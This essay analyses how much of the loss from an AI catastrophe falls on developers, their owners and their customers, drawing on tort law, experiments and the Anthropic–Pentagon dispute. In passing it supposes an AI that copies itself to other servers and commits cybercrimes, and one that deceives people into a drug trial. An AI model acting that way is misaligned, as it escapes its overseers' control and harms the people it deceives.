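# How much catastrophe risk AI developers bear compared with their customers

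## Externalities, catastrophes and a way to measure who bears the loss

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and charge people, businesses and governments to use them. If an AI system causes a catastrophe, most of the victims will probably be third parties, who neither helped build the system nor paid for it. Customers would still bear some of the loss, as would the developers, meaning the companies and their founders and shareholders.

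Who bears the loss matters because people tend to take more care to avoid their own losses. A founder who could lose a company, a fortune and their life would seem to have more reason for caution than a customer with a monthly subscription. Whether that is reason enough depends on how much of the loss would fall on other people, which economists call an externality.

### From a bakery to an AI model

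An externality is a cost that a transaction imposes on outsiders and that its price doesn't include. The essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* gives the example of a bakery whose noise bothers the neighbors. Suppose a loaf costs $4 to make and the noise from making it does $1 of harm. The customer pays for the flour and wages but not for the harm to the neighbors. A competitor could soundproof its ovens for 50 cents a loaf, but it would have to charge more and would lose customers, including people who would like a quieter street.

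A tax of $1 on every noisy loaf raises its cost to $5. A quiet loaf costs $4.50, so the bakery now saves money by soundproofing. Economists say that such a tax internalizes the cost, meaning that the person who makes the decision now bears it. Court-awarded damages or a bargain with the neighbors can do the same. Bargaining gets harder as the harm spreads. The bakery can hand out free bread on its own street, but it cannot negotiate with a whole city about smoke, and governments have to agree with one another about global pollution. The essay treats the risk of human extinction from AI as the most extreme case, made harder still because people disagree about whether the harm is real.

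Ordinary use of AI can harm outsiders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent (a system that acts on a customer's behalf) that orders supplies. Its orders affect a rival's revenue and a manufacturer's cash. If the supplies are critical to safety, they also affect the risk to workers. None of these parties agreed to hand the task to an agent.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) applies the same reasoning to the worst cases. He argues that developers create risks, such as an AI system helping terrorists build a bioweapon, but do not bear the resulting losses. He prefers lawsuits to a tax because economists can estimate how much a ton of carbon dioxide adds to climate change, but nobody can estimate how much a single decision at an AI company adds to these risks. After a harm occurs, however, investigators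 can often trace it to a particular system. Lawsuits therefore depend on a record that connects the harm to an actor.

### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

A price can reflect some harms even without lawsuits or taxes. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell 2010) compares two accidents at a pizza parlor. If the pizza gives customers food poisoning, they stop coming. If the delivery vans hit pedestrians, sales probably don't change, because the pizza is as good as before. So the parlor has a commercial reason to keep its kitchen clean but little commercial reason to train its drivers.

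Their real-world example is Exxon, whose tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The company's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the spill to $23.6 billion in the next. This fits the argument but is weak evidence on its own, because an oil company's revenue depends heavily on the oil price.

There is an important exception. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) models a dangerous product that a customer buys in a competitive market and that may injure somebody else. If the law holds the customer liable, the customer pays for the damage up to the value of their assets. When those assets cover the damage, the customer bears the full loss and will pay extra for a safer product, so manufacturers supply one. When they don't, the customer ignores any damage beyond their assets, and manufacturers underinvest in safety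 because they design for their customers. A firm with $10 million in assets whose AI agent does $1 billion of damage would have considered only 1% of that harm when choosing the agent.

Hay and Spier propose, in the simplest version of their model, that the manufacturer pay whatever damages the customer cannot. But they assume that manufacturers can always pay, which is doubtful for a catastrophe. Lawyers call a person or firm judgment-proof when the damages exceed what it owns.

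Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorts accidents by who gets hurt and by how much, with examples from AI:

| | Harm to the customer | Harm to a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A customer follows bad advice from a model and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces somebody's copyrighted text |
| Large (over $100 million) and rare | A coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a core technology platform | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

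Trout concludes from his review of the economic literature that market forces achieve much of what liability would when the victims are customers, and much less when they are third parties. A single accident can harm both groups. A shutdown of a core technology platform, for example, would affect many people who had never bought or heard of the coding agent that caused it. As accidents get larger, customers are likely to make up a smaller share of the victims, so the product's price reflects less of the harm.

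### Catastrophes with survivors and without

Size also matters because a survivable catastrophe, though a very large harm, leaves courts, markets and most people in existence, while an extinction-level catastrophe kills everyone, including developers and their customers.

After a survivable catastrophe, victims can sue, investors can sell their shares and customers can leave. Expecting these losses gives a developer a reason to be careful, but that incentive is limited because a company cannot lose more than it has. In an example from an essay in the magazine Noema, an AI system kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company, and any harm beyond that point would make no difference to its finances.

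After an extinction there would be no lawsuits and no share prices, so the prospect of being sued or losing share value can't deter anyone from causing one. Weil remarks in an online comment that liability does little good if "no one is alive to sue or be sued". A collapse that left survivors but no working courts would fall between the two definitions, but it would be like extinction in that nobody could sue.

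*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) notes that the United States still has little advance regulation of AI development and for now relies largely on tort law, under which injured people sue for damages. But according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil), most of the expected harm from AI comes from scenarios in which nobody could pay compensation.

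Weil's way around this is to charge developers for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary damages would come to $10 million. If a jury also found that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, Weil would add the expected cost of that risk, $2 billion, as punitive damages, or $20 million for each victim. He concedes that US courts normally require malice or recklessness for such awards. The scheme also depends on a near miss happening before any catastrophe, which isn't guaranteed.

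In a textbook externality, a third party bears the whole loss, but extinction would kill the developer too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build AI that matches humans in every area, and assumes that a catastrophe would strike every competitor equally. The risk is still an externality, because each competitor bears only part of the loss that its decision may cause.

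### Share, influence and private expected loss

How much of it, then? The simplest measure is the internalized share, the fraction of the total loss that falls on the person deciding:

**Internalized share = own loss / total loss**

This leaves out whether the person can do anything about the risk. Influence is the amount by which one actor's decision changes the probability of the catastrophe. Multiplying it by the actor's own loss gives the cost that a purely self-interested person would count:

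**Private expected loss = influence × own loss**

Imagine a town below an aging dam. If the dam fails, the town loses $300 million, and two people each lose a $300,000 house. One is an ordinary resident wondering whether to write to the council about cracks in the dam. The other operates the dam and is deciding whether to pay for an inspection.

| | Resident | Dam operator |
|---|---|---|
| Own loss | $300,000 | $300,000 |
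| Internalized share | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Influence on the probability of failure | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Private expected loss | 3 cents | $3,000 |
| Expected loss to the whole town | $30 | $3 million |

The resident and the operator have identical shares, but the operator has 100,000 times as much reason to act because she has more influence. The resident stands to gain 3 cents, which does not cover the stamp. The operator would spend $1,000 of her own money on the inspection but not $50,000, although the town as a whole would gain sixty times that amount. Because the internalized share is 0.1% for both, each would spend at most a thousandth of what would be worthwhile for the town.

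At an AI company, an employee is like the resident and the chief executive is like the operator. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* argues that an employee who fears extinction gains little by quitting, because the company will hire a replacement who is nearly as good. One reader answered that this may be true of the employee but is hardly true of the chief executive, who decides where the company's resources go. Both would die in an extinction, so if every life counts equally, they bear the same share of the loss and differ only in their influence.

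A large personal loss can be a small share of the total. Someone who dies in an extinction loses everything, but so does everyone else, so that person's share is roughly one in eight billion. To isolate what fear for oneself contributes, private expected loss deliberately excludes the concern many founders and customers have for strangers, as well as the money developers earn from the decisions that create the risk.

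### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The view that AI developers bear too little of the harm they may cause is now fairly mainstream. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts and on nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies, lists market failure among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. According to the report, many potential harms fall on third parties, so companies may lack sufficient incentive to reduce them. For example, when a system lets people create intimate images of somebody without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not part of the cost of developing the product. The incentive weakens further when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

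Bengio and colleagues also point out that a company may lose customers to a less careful rival if it delays a release for more testing. Victims can already sue, but it is unclear how well existing law will work when responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the point to catastrophes, arguing that companies collect the gains from frontier development but do not account for the cost of catastrophic risk when they decide on release and scaling. These arguments address the direction of the incentive but not its size.

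*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated 24 risks, each person covering only the areas they knew. For 18 of the risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more if organizations and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

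They also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. The typical median ratings were:

| | Vulnerability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public affected by AI | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |

AI users were about as vulnerable as the public, and governments and regulators were about as responsible as the developers. Saeri and colleagues interpret the mismatch as a sign of misaligned incentives, because the people best placed to reduce the risks are not the most exposed to them.

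That seems right, but the ratings do not measure the share of the loss that each group bears. A 4 for the public and a 3 for developers does not mean that the loss divides four to three. The developers' score is only about a point lower, which suggests that they also have something to lose. But it mainly reflects liability, damage to reputation and regulation, which can affect developers only if the world survives. The responsibility scores combine obligation, capability and causal contribution, so they do not measure influence, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not ask separately whose action would be pivotal. The panelists may also be more worried than their colleagues, since people concerned about AI risk are probably more likely to volunteer for surveys on it.

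Even so, the study fits what the economics suggests. Customers have little reason to pay to protect strangers, so developers face weak demand for that protection. Developers have more at stake than a typical customer and far more influence over what happens, but having more to lose than their customers is not enough to make up for the missing demand. The dam operator had 100,000 times the resident's incentive and still would not have paid for a $50,000 inspection.

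## What a customer stands to lose and what one purchase changes

A customer who dies in an AI catastrophe loses as much as anyone can. So the argument that customers have almost no reason to pay for safety can't depend on their having little at stake, and it relies on three other premises.

Most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on people other than the customer. A catastrophe that killed 1% of humanity would kill about 80 million people, but a purely self-interested customer would count only her own 1% chance of dying.

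One subscription barely changes the probability. A developer with ten million subscribers won't train its next model differently because one of them left.

A safer model also protects people who didn't pay for it. A carmaker can limit airbags to customers who pay for them, but nobody can lower the risk of global catastrophe for one customer and not for another. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and they call a person who enjoys it while others pay for it a free rider.

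Suppose a developer with 10 million subscribers could run a safety program for $240 million a year, or $24 per subscriber. Suppose also that the program would cut the yearly chance of the catastrophe above by one in 1,000. Each person's yearly chance of dying would then fall by one in 100,000. A subscriber who would pay $100 to avoid a risk of that size should be happy with a rule that charged every subscriber $24 a year.

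Without such a rule, she decides only about her own $24. If the program's effect is proportional to its budget, her payment lowers her chance of dying by one in a trillion, which is worth a thousandth of a cent to her. Leaving out that thousandth of a cent, her choices look like this:

| | Other subscribers pay | Other subscribers don't pay |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | Gains $76 | Loses $24 |
| She doesn't pay | Gains $100 | Gains nothing |

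Whatever the others do, she is $24 better off not paying. If all ten million reason this way, there is no program and each misses out on a $76 gain. The noisy bakery's customers in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* face the same problem.

However, this argument assumes that customers are self-interested. In this example the program would save 80,000 lives a year on average, or one for every $3,000. A subscriber who cared about strangers might think that an excellent use of $24, because so many people are at risk that even her tiny influence matters. She would have to trust the developer to spend the money on safety. Whether customers would pay then depends on how people actually behave.

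### What buyers pay to spare others

People seem willing to pay for protection when they use AI, at least for themselves. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each chose six times between two hypothetical plans, with the option of taking neither. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the amount for avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

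These plans were imaginary. More than 80% of the users said they worried about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. An experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) was more encouraging. Participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak, and the average bid was close to the theoretical optimum.

In both cases buyers were paying to protect themselves, so neither result shows what they would pay to reduce a risk they share with eight billion people. Zou also found that roughly 60% of users did not know whether their assistant's developer trains on their conversations, which is fairly simple to look up. It is much harder to find out whether one company's models are less likely than another's to cause a catastrophe, so even a customer willing to pay to reduce that risk might not know which product to buy.

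The evidence on paying to spare strangers from harm comes from outside AI. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2013), in *Do markets erode social responsibility?*, set up a laboratory market in which one version of a product was cheap to make but imposed a loss on a bystander, while another cost more and reduced the harm. In Switzerland, many consumers and firms consistently preferred the less harmful product, and it sold at a higher price. These results generally held when the researchers added competition between sellers or gave consumers less information.

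In the market experiment, published in a journal in 2015, the harmful product was significantly more common in China than in Switzerland, although outside the market, Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others. In both countries, people were less considerate as consumers than when they faced a comparable choice on their own.

A later experiment by Bartling, Valero and Weber, in *Is Social Responsibility a Normal Good?*, used a similar design with a wider range of products. Each market had six firms, six consumers and six bystanders, and ran for 30 rounds. In the first ten rounds, everybody started each round with 100 points. A consumer could buy one product, worth 70 points to them. The most harmful version cost 20 points to make and took 10 points from each bystander, while the harmless version cost 30 points to make. Nine other versions fell in between. Each extra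 point of production cost spared the bystanders six points in total.

After the tenth round, the researchers raised some consumers' incomes. Those consumers bought products that did less harm, but the effect was large and statistically significant only when the raise was substantial, comparable to China's growth in income per person between 2006 and 2017. Firms also captured part of the extra money by raising their markups on the less harmful products. An AI developer with a reputation for caution could likewise charge a premium without spending all of it on safety.

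Buyers were less generous in an experiment by Friedrichsen (2017), which Bartling and colleagues describe. Consumers could buy from a firm that charged more and paid its worker more, but they did so in only 13.8% of their choices. However, the workers earned slightly more than the firms on average, so a consumer who wanted equal incomes had a reason to buy from the cheaper firm.

These experiments are good evidence that buyers don't ignore harm to strangers, but weaker evidence about how buyers respond to the risk of catastrophe. In the later market, a consumer who switched from the most harmful product to the harmless one spared bystanders 60 points with certainty, and learned at the end of the round how the purchase had affected them. The subscriber in the earlier example changes the probability of a catastrophe by one in ten billion and will never know whether her $24 made a difference.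 Her purchase might do more good in expectation, but people may respond differently to a tiny chance of preventing an enormous harm than to a certain, visible benefit.

### How customers reacted to the Pentagon dispute

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government in early 2026 provided a test outside the laboratory. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for "all lawful purposes", potentially including surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk.

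Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement included the same core limits Anthropic had demanded. Many ChatGPT users were unconvinced, and posts urging people to "Cancel ChatGPT" spread online.

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower. On Saturday, February 28, American users uninstalled the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, and exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time on March 2. Some of the new users were paying, since Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions also rose 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday.

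The daily percentages make the protest look bigger than it was. A fourfold increase in uninstalls may still be a small fraction of an app's users, and ChatGPT's daily US audience fell only 2% from the previous week. Its worldwide mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. 9to5Mac reported that the backlash had pushed Claude to the top of the App Store only briefly. Claude had been in the top ten since Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, so the dispute can't explain all of its new users. In Zou's survey that June, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Claude for 7%.

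Anthropic was doing much better with businesses. Ramp, a corporate card company, tracks which AI developers its customers pay. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reports in *How did Anthropic do it?* that 24.4% of businesses paid Anthropic in February, up from about 4% a year earlier. Among businesses buying AI for the first time, Anthropic won about 70% of head-to-head contests with OpenAI.

Kharazian found this surprising because Anthropic charged more for a coding product that performed about as well as OpenAI's. He suggested that Claude had become "cool" and that the Pentagon backlash had made choosing it partly a matter of identity. But OpenAI didn't announce its agreement until the end of February, so the backlash can't explain much of that month's growth. Anthropic passed OpenAI in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. Some customers'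 approval of Anthropic's stand could have contributed, but the trend had started long before.

Other businesses backed away. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarizes court filings in which Anthropic's executives described the damage:

- One partner switched to a rival's model for a deployment at the US Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue.
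- Negotiations with financial institutions, worth about $180 million together, ran into trouble.
- A financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million, citing the situation with the Pentagon.
- More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

Anthropic was asking a court to block the designation, so its executives had a reason to emphasize the harm. Still, their examples suggest that these businesses feared the government's reaction. The examples don't show that the businesses objected to limits on surveillance or weapons.

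The episode is evidence that some customers will act when they dislike how a company's technology might affect others. But this was an easy case. Customers could learn from the news what each company had done, there was a good alternative, and anyone using a free account could switch without paying more. Domestic surveillance could also affect the customers themselves.

We can learn much less about catastrophe risk from the dispute. The protesters didn't have to judge which company's future models were more likely to escape human control. They also switched from one leading developer to another when they left ChatGPT for Claude, which didn't obviously make a catastrophe less likely. Because OpenAI took Anthropic's place within hours, the dispute also lends some support to the familiar excuse that someone else will do it anyway.

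### Business customers and the supply chain

Businesses have reasons to care about AI safety that individual subscribers lack. If a company's AI agent leaks data or gives clients false information, the company may lose those clients or face a lawsuit. Businesses therefore tend to want reliable models, good security and a contract that protects them when something goes wrong.

Customers also want low prices. Kharazian cautioned that Ramp's figures didn't guarantee Anthropic's lead, citing the cost of its models, frequent outages and growing dissatisfaction with results. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of one company calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". That may be an exaggeration, since Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that many businesses were sensitive to price, but that cheaper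 models had not visibly reduced the share paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

Contracts give businesses some protection, but they mainly divide losses between the developer and the customer. With an indemnity, the developer promises to cover certain claims that others bring against the customer. A liability cap limits how much the developer must pay. If a hospital pays $2 million a year for a model, its contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, and an error leaves the hospital owing patients $50 million, the hospital can recover $2 million from the developer and must cover the other $48 million itself.

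The cap on the developer's liability gives the hospital more reason to check the model and the developer less reason to improve it. An unlimited indemnity from the developer would do the opposite. But both clauses only divide losses that the hospital or the developer would have to pay anyway, so neither covers damage beyond what the two can afford.

For smaller accidents, business customers may demand a lot of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

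The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, after which the agencies decide how much safety training to add themselves and how much to sell. Each agency aims for this total level of safety training, counting what it gets from the provider:

**Target level = (βbA / λ)^(1 / (1 + β))**

Here *b* is the agency's added cost from accidents when the model lacks safety training, *A* is how strongly the agency's profit responds to its costs, *λ* is the price of a unit of training, and *β* is how quickly accidents fall as training increases. The agency wants more training if accidents become more expensive and less if training becomes more expensive.

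An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win bookings from its rivals. Much of its gain from those bookings is a loss to the other agencies. Each agency ignores that loss, so together they spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. With five agencies, fairly similar services (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and *β* equal to 1, his formulas imply a target about 1.9 times the profit-maximizing level.

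This contradicts the idea that competition always makes companies neglect safety. But the benchmark, the level of safety that maximizes the industry's profit, is low. An industry can make more money by tolerating accidents that hurt its customers, so a product can exceed that level and still not be safe enough. Tsoy also compares the result with a broader measure that includes what consumers gain from the product but doesn't directly count the harm they suffer in accidents.

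The provider's safety work benefits every agency, but its fees recover only part of that benefit. With a flat subscription fee and equal bargaining power, the provider receives half of the gain and pays the whole cost. The agencies together might be willing to pay for more safety work, but each negotiates separately, so the free-rider problem reappears among businesses.

The agencies can partly make up for this. As long as they do some safety training of their own, they add enough to reach their target, although each pays for work the provider could have done once for everyone. That seems plausible for a chatbot that misstates a cancellation policy. But a travel agency can't do much about a model that might copy itself to other servers, and has little reason to try.

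Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The agencies in his model invest because accidents cost them money, through damaged reputations or regulatory penalties. If a type of harm costs them nothing, *b* and their target are both zero, and they also won't pay the provider extra to prevent it. The model therefore leads to the same conclusion as the free-rider argument when harm falls entirely on strangers.

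Some of the safety training that businesses pay for could also protect strangers. Tsoy, for example, lists a model's refusal to help with misconduct among the things that safety training can improve. How much business demand reduces catastrophe risk depends on how often the same work prevents both everyday accidents and disasters.

### When a buyer is too big to ignore

Some buyers have enough influence that the usual argument that one purchase changes little doesn't apply to them. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. A developer would certainly notice if that customer left. But being large doesn't make a company care about harm to strangers, and a customer with a bill that size would probably use its influence to negotiate a lower price first.

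A government has a stronger reason than a single subscriber to care about extinction risk. The United States has roughly 340 million residents, about 4% of the world's population. If its government valued each of their lives equally, it would count about 4% of the lives lost in an extinction, while a self-interested subscriber would count one in eight billion. The government can also change developers' behavior through its contracts and laws, so in theory it should be an ideal customer to push for safety.

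In its dispute with Anthropic, however, the US government used its buying power to demand fewer limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. A customer can see a restriction that protects somebody else as a defect. The appeals court noted that Claude's restrictions had repeatedly stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested.

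Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal judge in California found that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, the appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one in a parallel case. The majority wrote that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks. Those risks include falling behind militarily, so a government that cares about its citizens' lives may still choose the less restricted model.

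A cloud company that sells AI models to thousands of businesses could also have considerable influence, for example by refusing to offer a model that failed a safety test, but it would lose sales. Unless a catastrophe would cost it more than those sales, its incentives would resemble those of Tsoy's travel agencies.

Small customers can gain influence by acting together. In the earlier example of a program that costs each subscriber $24, subscribers could sign a pledge to pay only if enough others do. If 2.4 million sign, they can fund 24% of the program, which gives each of them $24 worth of protection. If more sign, even selfish subscribers are better off than with no program. Each would still prefer to let the others sign, so the pledge works best if everyone believes it will fail without them. It would also need a way to check that the developer had spent the money as promised.

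## What developers lose in a catastrophe they survive

Even if customers won't pay much to protect strangers, a developer may protect them out of self-interest. A survivable catastrophe could cost its owners money through lawsuits and lost trust, although company law limits how much they can lose.

### Why a company's losses stop at its value

People who buy shares in a company normally risk only the money they put in. If a company with $10 billion in assets owes its victims $50 billion, the victims can take the $10 billion, but they can't claim the shareholders' homes or savings. This rule, called limited liability, lets people invest in a business without watching everything its managers do. It also leaves the victims to bear the other $40 billion of harm, for which the company is judgment-proof.

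When the harm is larger than the company's value, the company's internalized share therefore has a ceiling:

**Company's internalized share ≤ (company's value / total harm) × chance of being made to pay**

The chance that a developer will have to pay for the harm may be well below 100%. Investigators may fail to trace the harm to a particular model. Even if they succeed, victims usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer didn't take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a criminal who gets around a model's safeguards and uses it to run a massive internet scam. He thinks the developer would probably escape liability if it had done all the standard testing, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards might fail.

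Two past disasters give a sense of the sums involved. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Anthropic was worth around $1.1 trillion the day after its shares began trading in November 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. If one of its models caused a harm of either size, the ceiling would be:

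| | Harm the size of Katrina | Harm the size of the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Most the owners could lose in damages | $125 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Internalized share if the company is certain to pay | 100% | 6.9% |
| Internalized share if it has a 50% chance of paying | 50% | 3.4% |

Victims could never collect Anthropic's full value of $1.1 trillion. Most of it reflects expected future profits, and investors would stop expecting those long before a verdict. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the money the company had on hand in October at $131 billion, or 0.8% of the cost of the pandemic. But the owners would lose the rest of the company's value whether or not victims received it, which gives them a reason to be careful.

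Anthropic has more to lose than it did in March 2025, when investors valued it at $61.5 billion and it could have borne at most 0.4% of a pandemic-sized harm. A developer becomes less judgment-proof as it grows, unless the harm its models could do grows faster.

A 6.9% share of a harm this large is also a lot of money. If Anthropic could cut the chance of such a disaster by one percentage point, its owners would gain up to $11 billion. They should be willing to spend $5 billion on the necessary precautions, but they would refuse to spend $20 billion, even though the country would gain $160 billion.

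### Why owners may prefer the gamble

Limited losses can also make a risk attractive. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can release a new model now or spend a year making it safe. Releasing it now has a 90% chance of adding $300 billion to the company's value and a 10% chance of doing $5 trillion of harm, which would bankrupt the company. If it waits, its value stays the same.

Releasing the model now gives the owners an expected gain of $270 billion and an expected loss of $100 billion, for an expected net gain of $170 billion. If they had to bear all of the harm, they would have an expected net loss of $230 billion. Making the harm ten times larger wouldn't change their decision to release it.

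The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling described a similar problem with debt in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). An owner who has borrowed heavily may choose a risky project over a safe one, because she keeps the gains if it succeeds while her lenders bear much of the loss if it fails. Lenders know this, so they charge more interest or write limits on risk into the contract. Most victims of an AI catastrophe can't do that, because they will never have dealt with the company.

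Real owners may be more cautious than this. A founder whose fortune is nearly all in one company might refuse a coin toss between $50 billion and nothing, even if she has only $20 billion now. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies would mind the risk less. The temptation to gamble is probably strongest at a developer that is about to run out of money, because its owners' shares are already worth almost nothing.

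### Who would lose the money

When a company loses value, each owner loses in proportion to their stake. *Anthropic IPO* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) gives the founders' combined stake in Anthropic at the listing, and *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the stakes of its two largest investors. The figures for the other companies are approximate and date from 2025. They will have changed since, because OpenAI has sold new shares and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business, has gone public.

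| Company | Holder | Share of the company | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders together | 12.6% | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6% | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4% | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27% | October 2025 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | About 26% | October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | No direct stake | October 2025 |
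| Alphabet (owner of Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, founders | About 6% each | 2025 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, founder | About 13% | 2025 |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, founder | About 42% | 2025 |

Anthropic's ownership percentages depend on which shares are counted. Amazon also holds notes that it could exchange for shares, which would raise its stake to 23.6%. Lichtenberg (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that the founders owned about 10%, based on a June count that included those shares and others that Anthropic might issue.

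Each Anthropic founder owns about 1.8% of the company, a stake worth roughly $20 billion. If a pandemic-sized catastrophe wiped out Anthropic, each founder's loss would equal about an eighth of 1% of the total harm, and Amazon's would equal about 1%. Each founder also sold about $280 million of shares in the listing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and limited liability would normally protect that money if the company collapsed.

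All seven have also promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, although the promise isn't legally binding. Keeping it would leave each with about $4 billion to lose personally. But they would presumably also mind losing the other $16 billion if they hope to do a lot of good with it.

If OpenAI's share price fell, its foundation would have less money for charitable work, but that loss would not make any individual poorer. If Altman still has no direct stake, he would lose nothing as a shareholder, though he could lose his job and reputation.

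Amazon and Google have more at stake in Anthropic than their shares. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by 2033, and it couldn't keep those commitments if it went bankrupt. However, both companies sell competing models and would gain some of Anthropic's customers. They also have no vote at Anthropic, so their losses may have little effect on its decisions.

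### What insurers will cover

Insurance could pay for harm beyond a company's own assets. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document describing the company to investors before it sells shares, that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

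Companies fill these documents with warnings partly to protect against shareholder lawsuits, so the passage isn't evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about insurance, because Anthropic gains little by telling investors that its coverage is limited. Its insurance already didn't fully pay for a far smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

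OpenAI seems to have had similar trouble. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that the company had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person who knew the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is about 0.25% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

Insurers are used to large losses, but they rely on most of their clients not having accidents at the same time. A car insurer can pay for one driver's crash with the premiums of thousands of drivers who didn't crash. But if a widely used AI model has a dangerous flaw, thousands of businesses could make claims in the same week. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers can't afford this kind of loss.

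### Proposals to make developers pay more

Weil would first make developers strictly liable, so that they paid for harm their models caused even if they had taken reasonable care. Courts already apply this rule to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Strict liability would make developers more likely to have to pay, but they still couldn't pay for harms that exceeded what the company was worth. For those harms, he proposes punitive damages after near misses, as in the earlier drug trial example.

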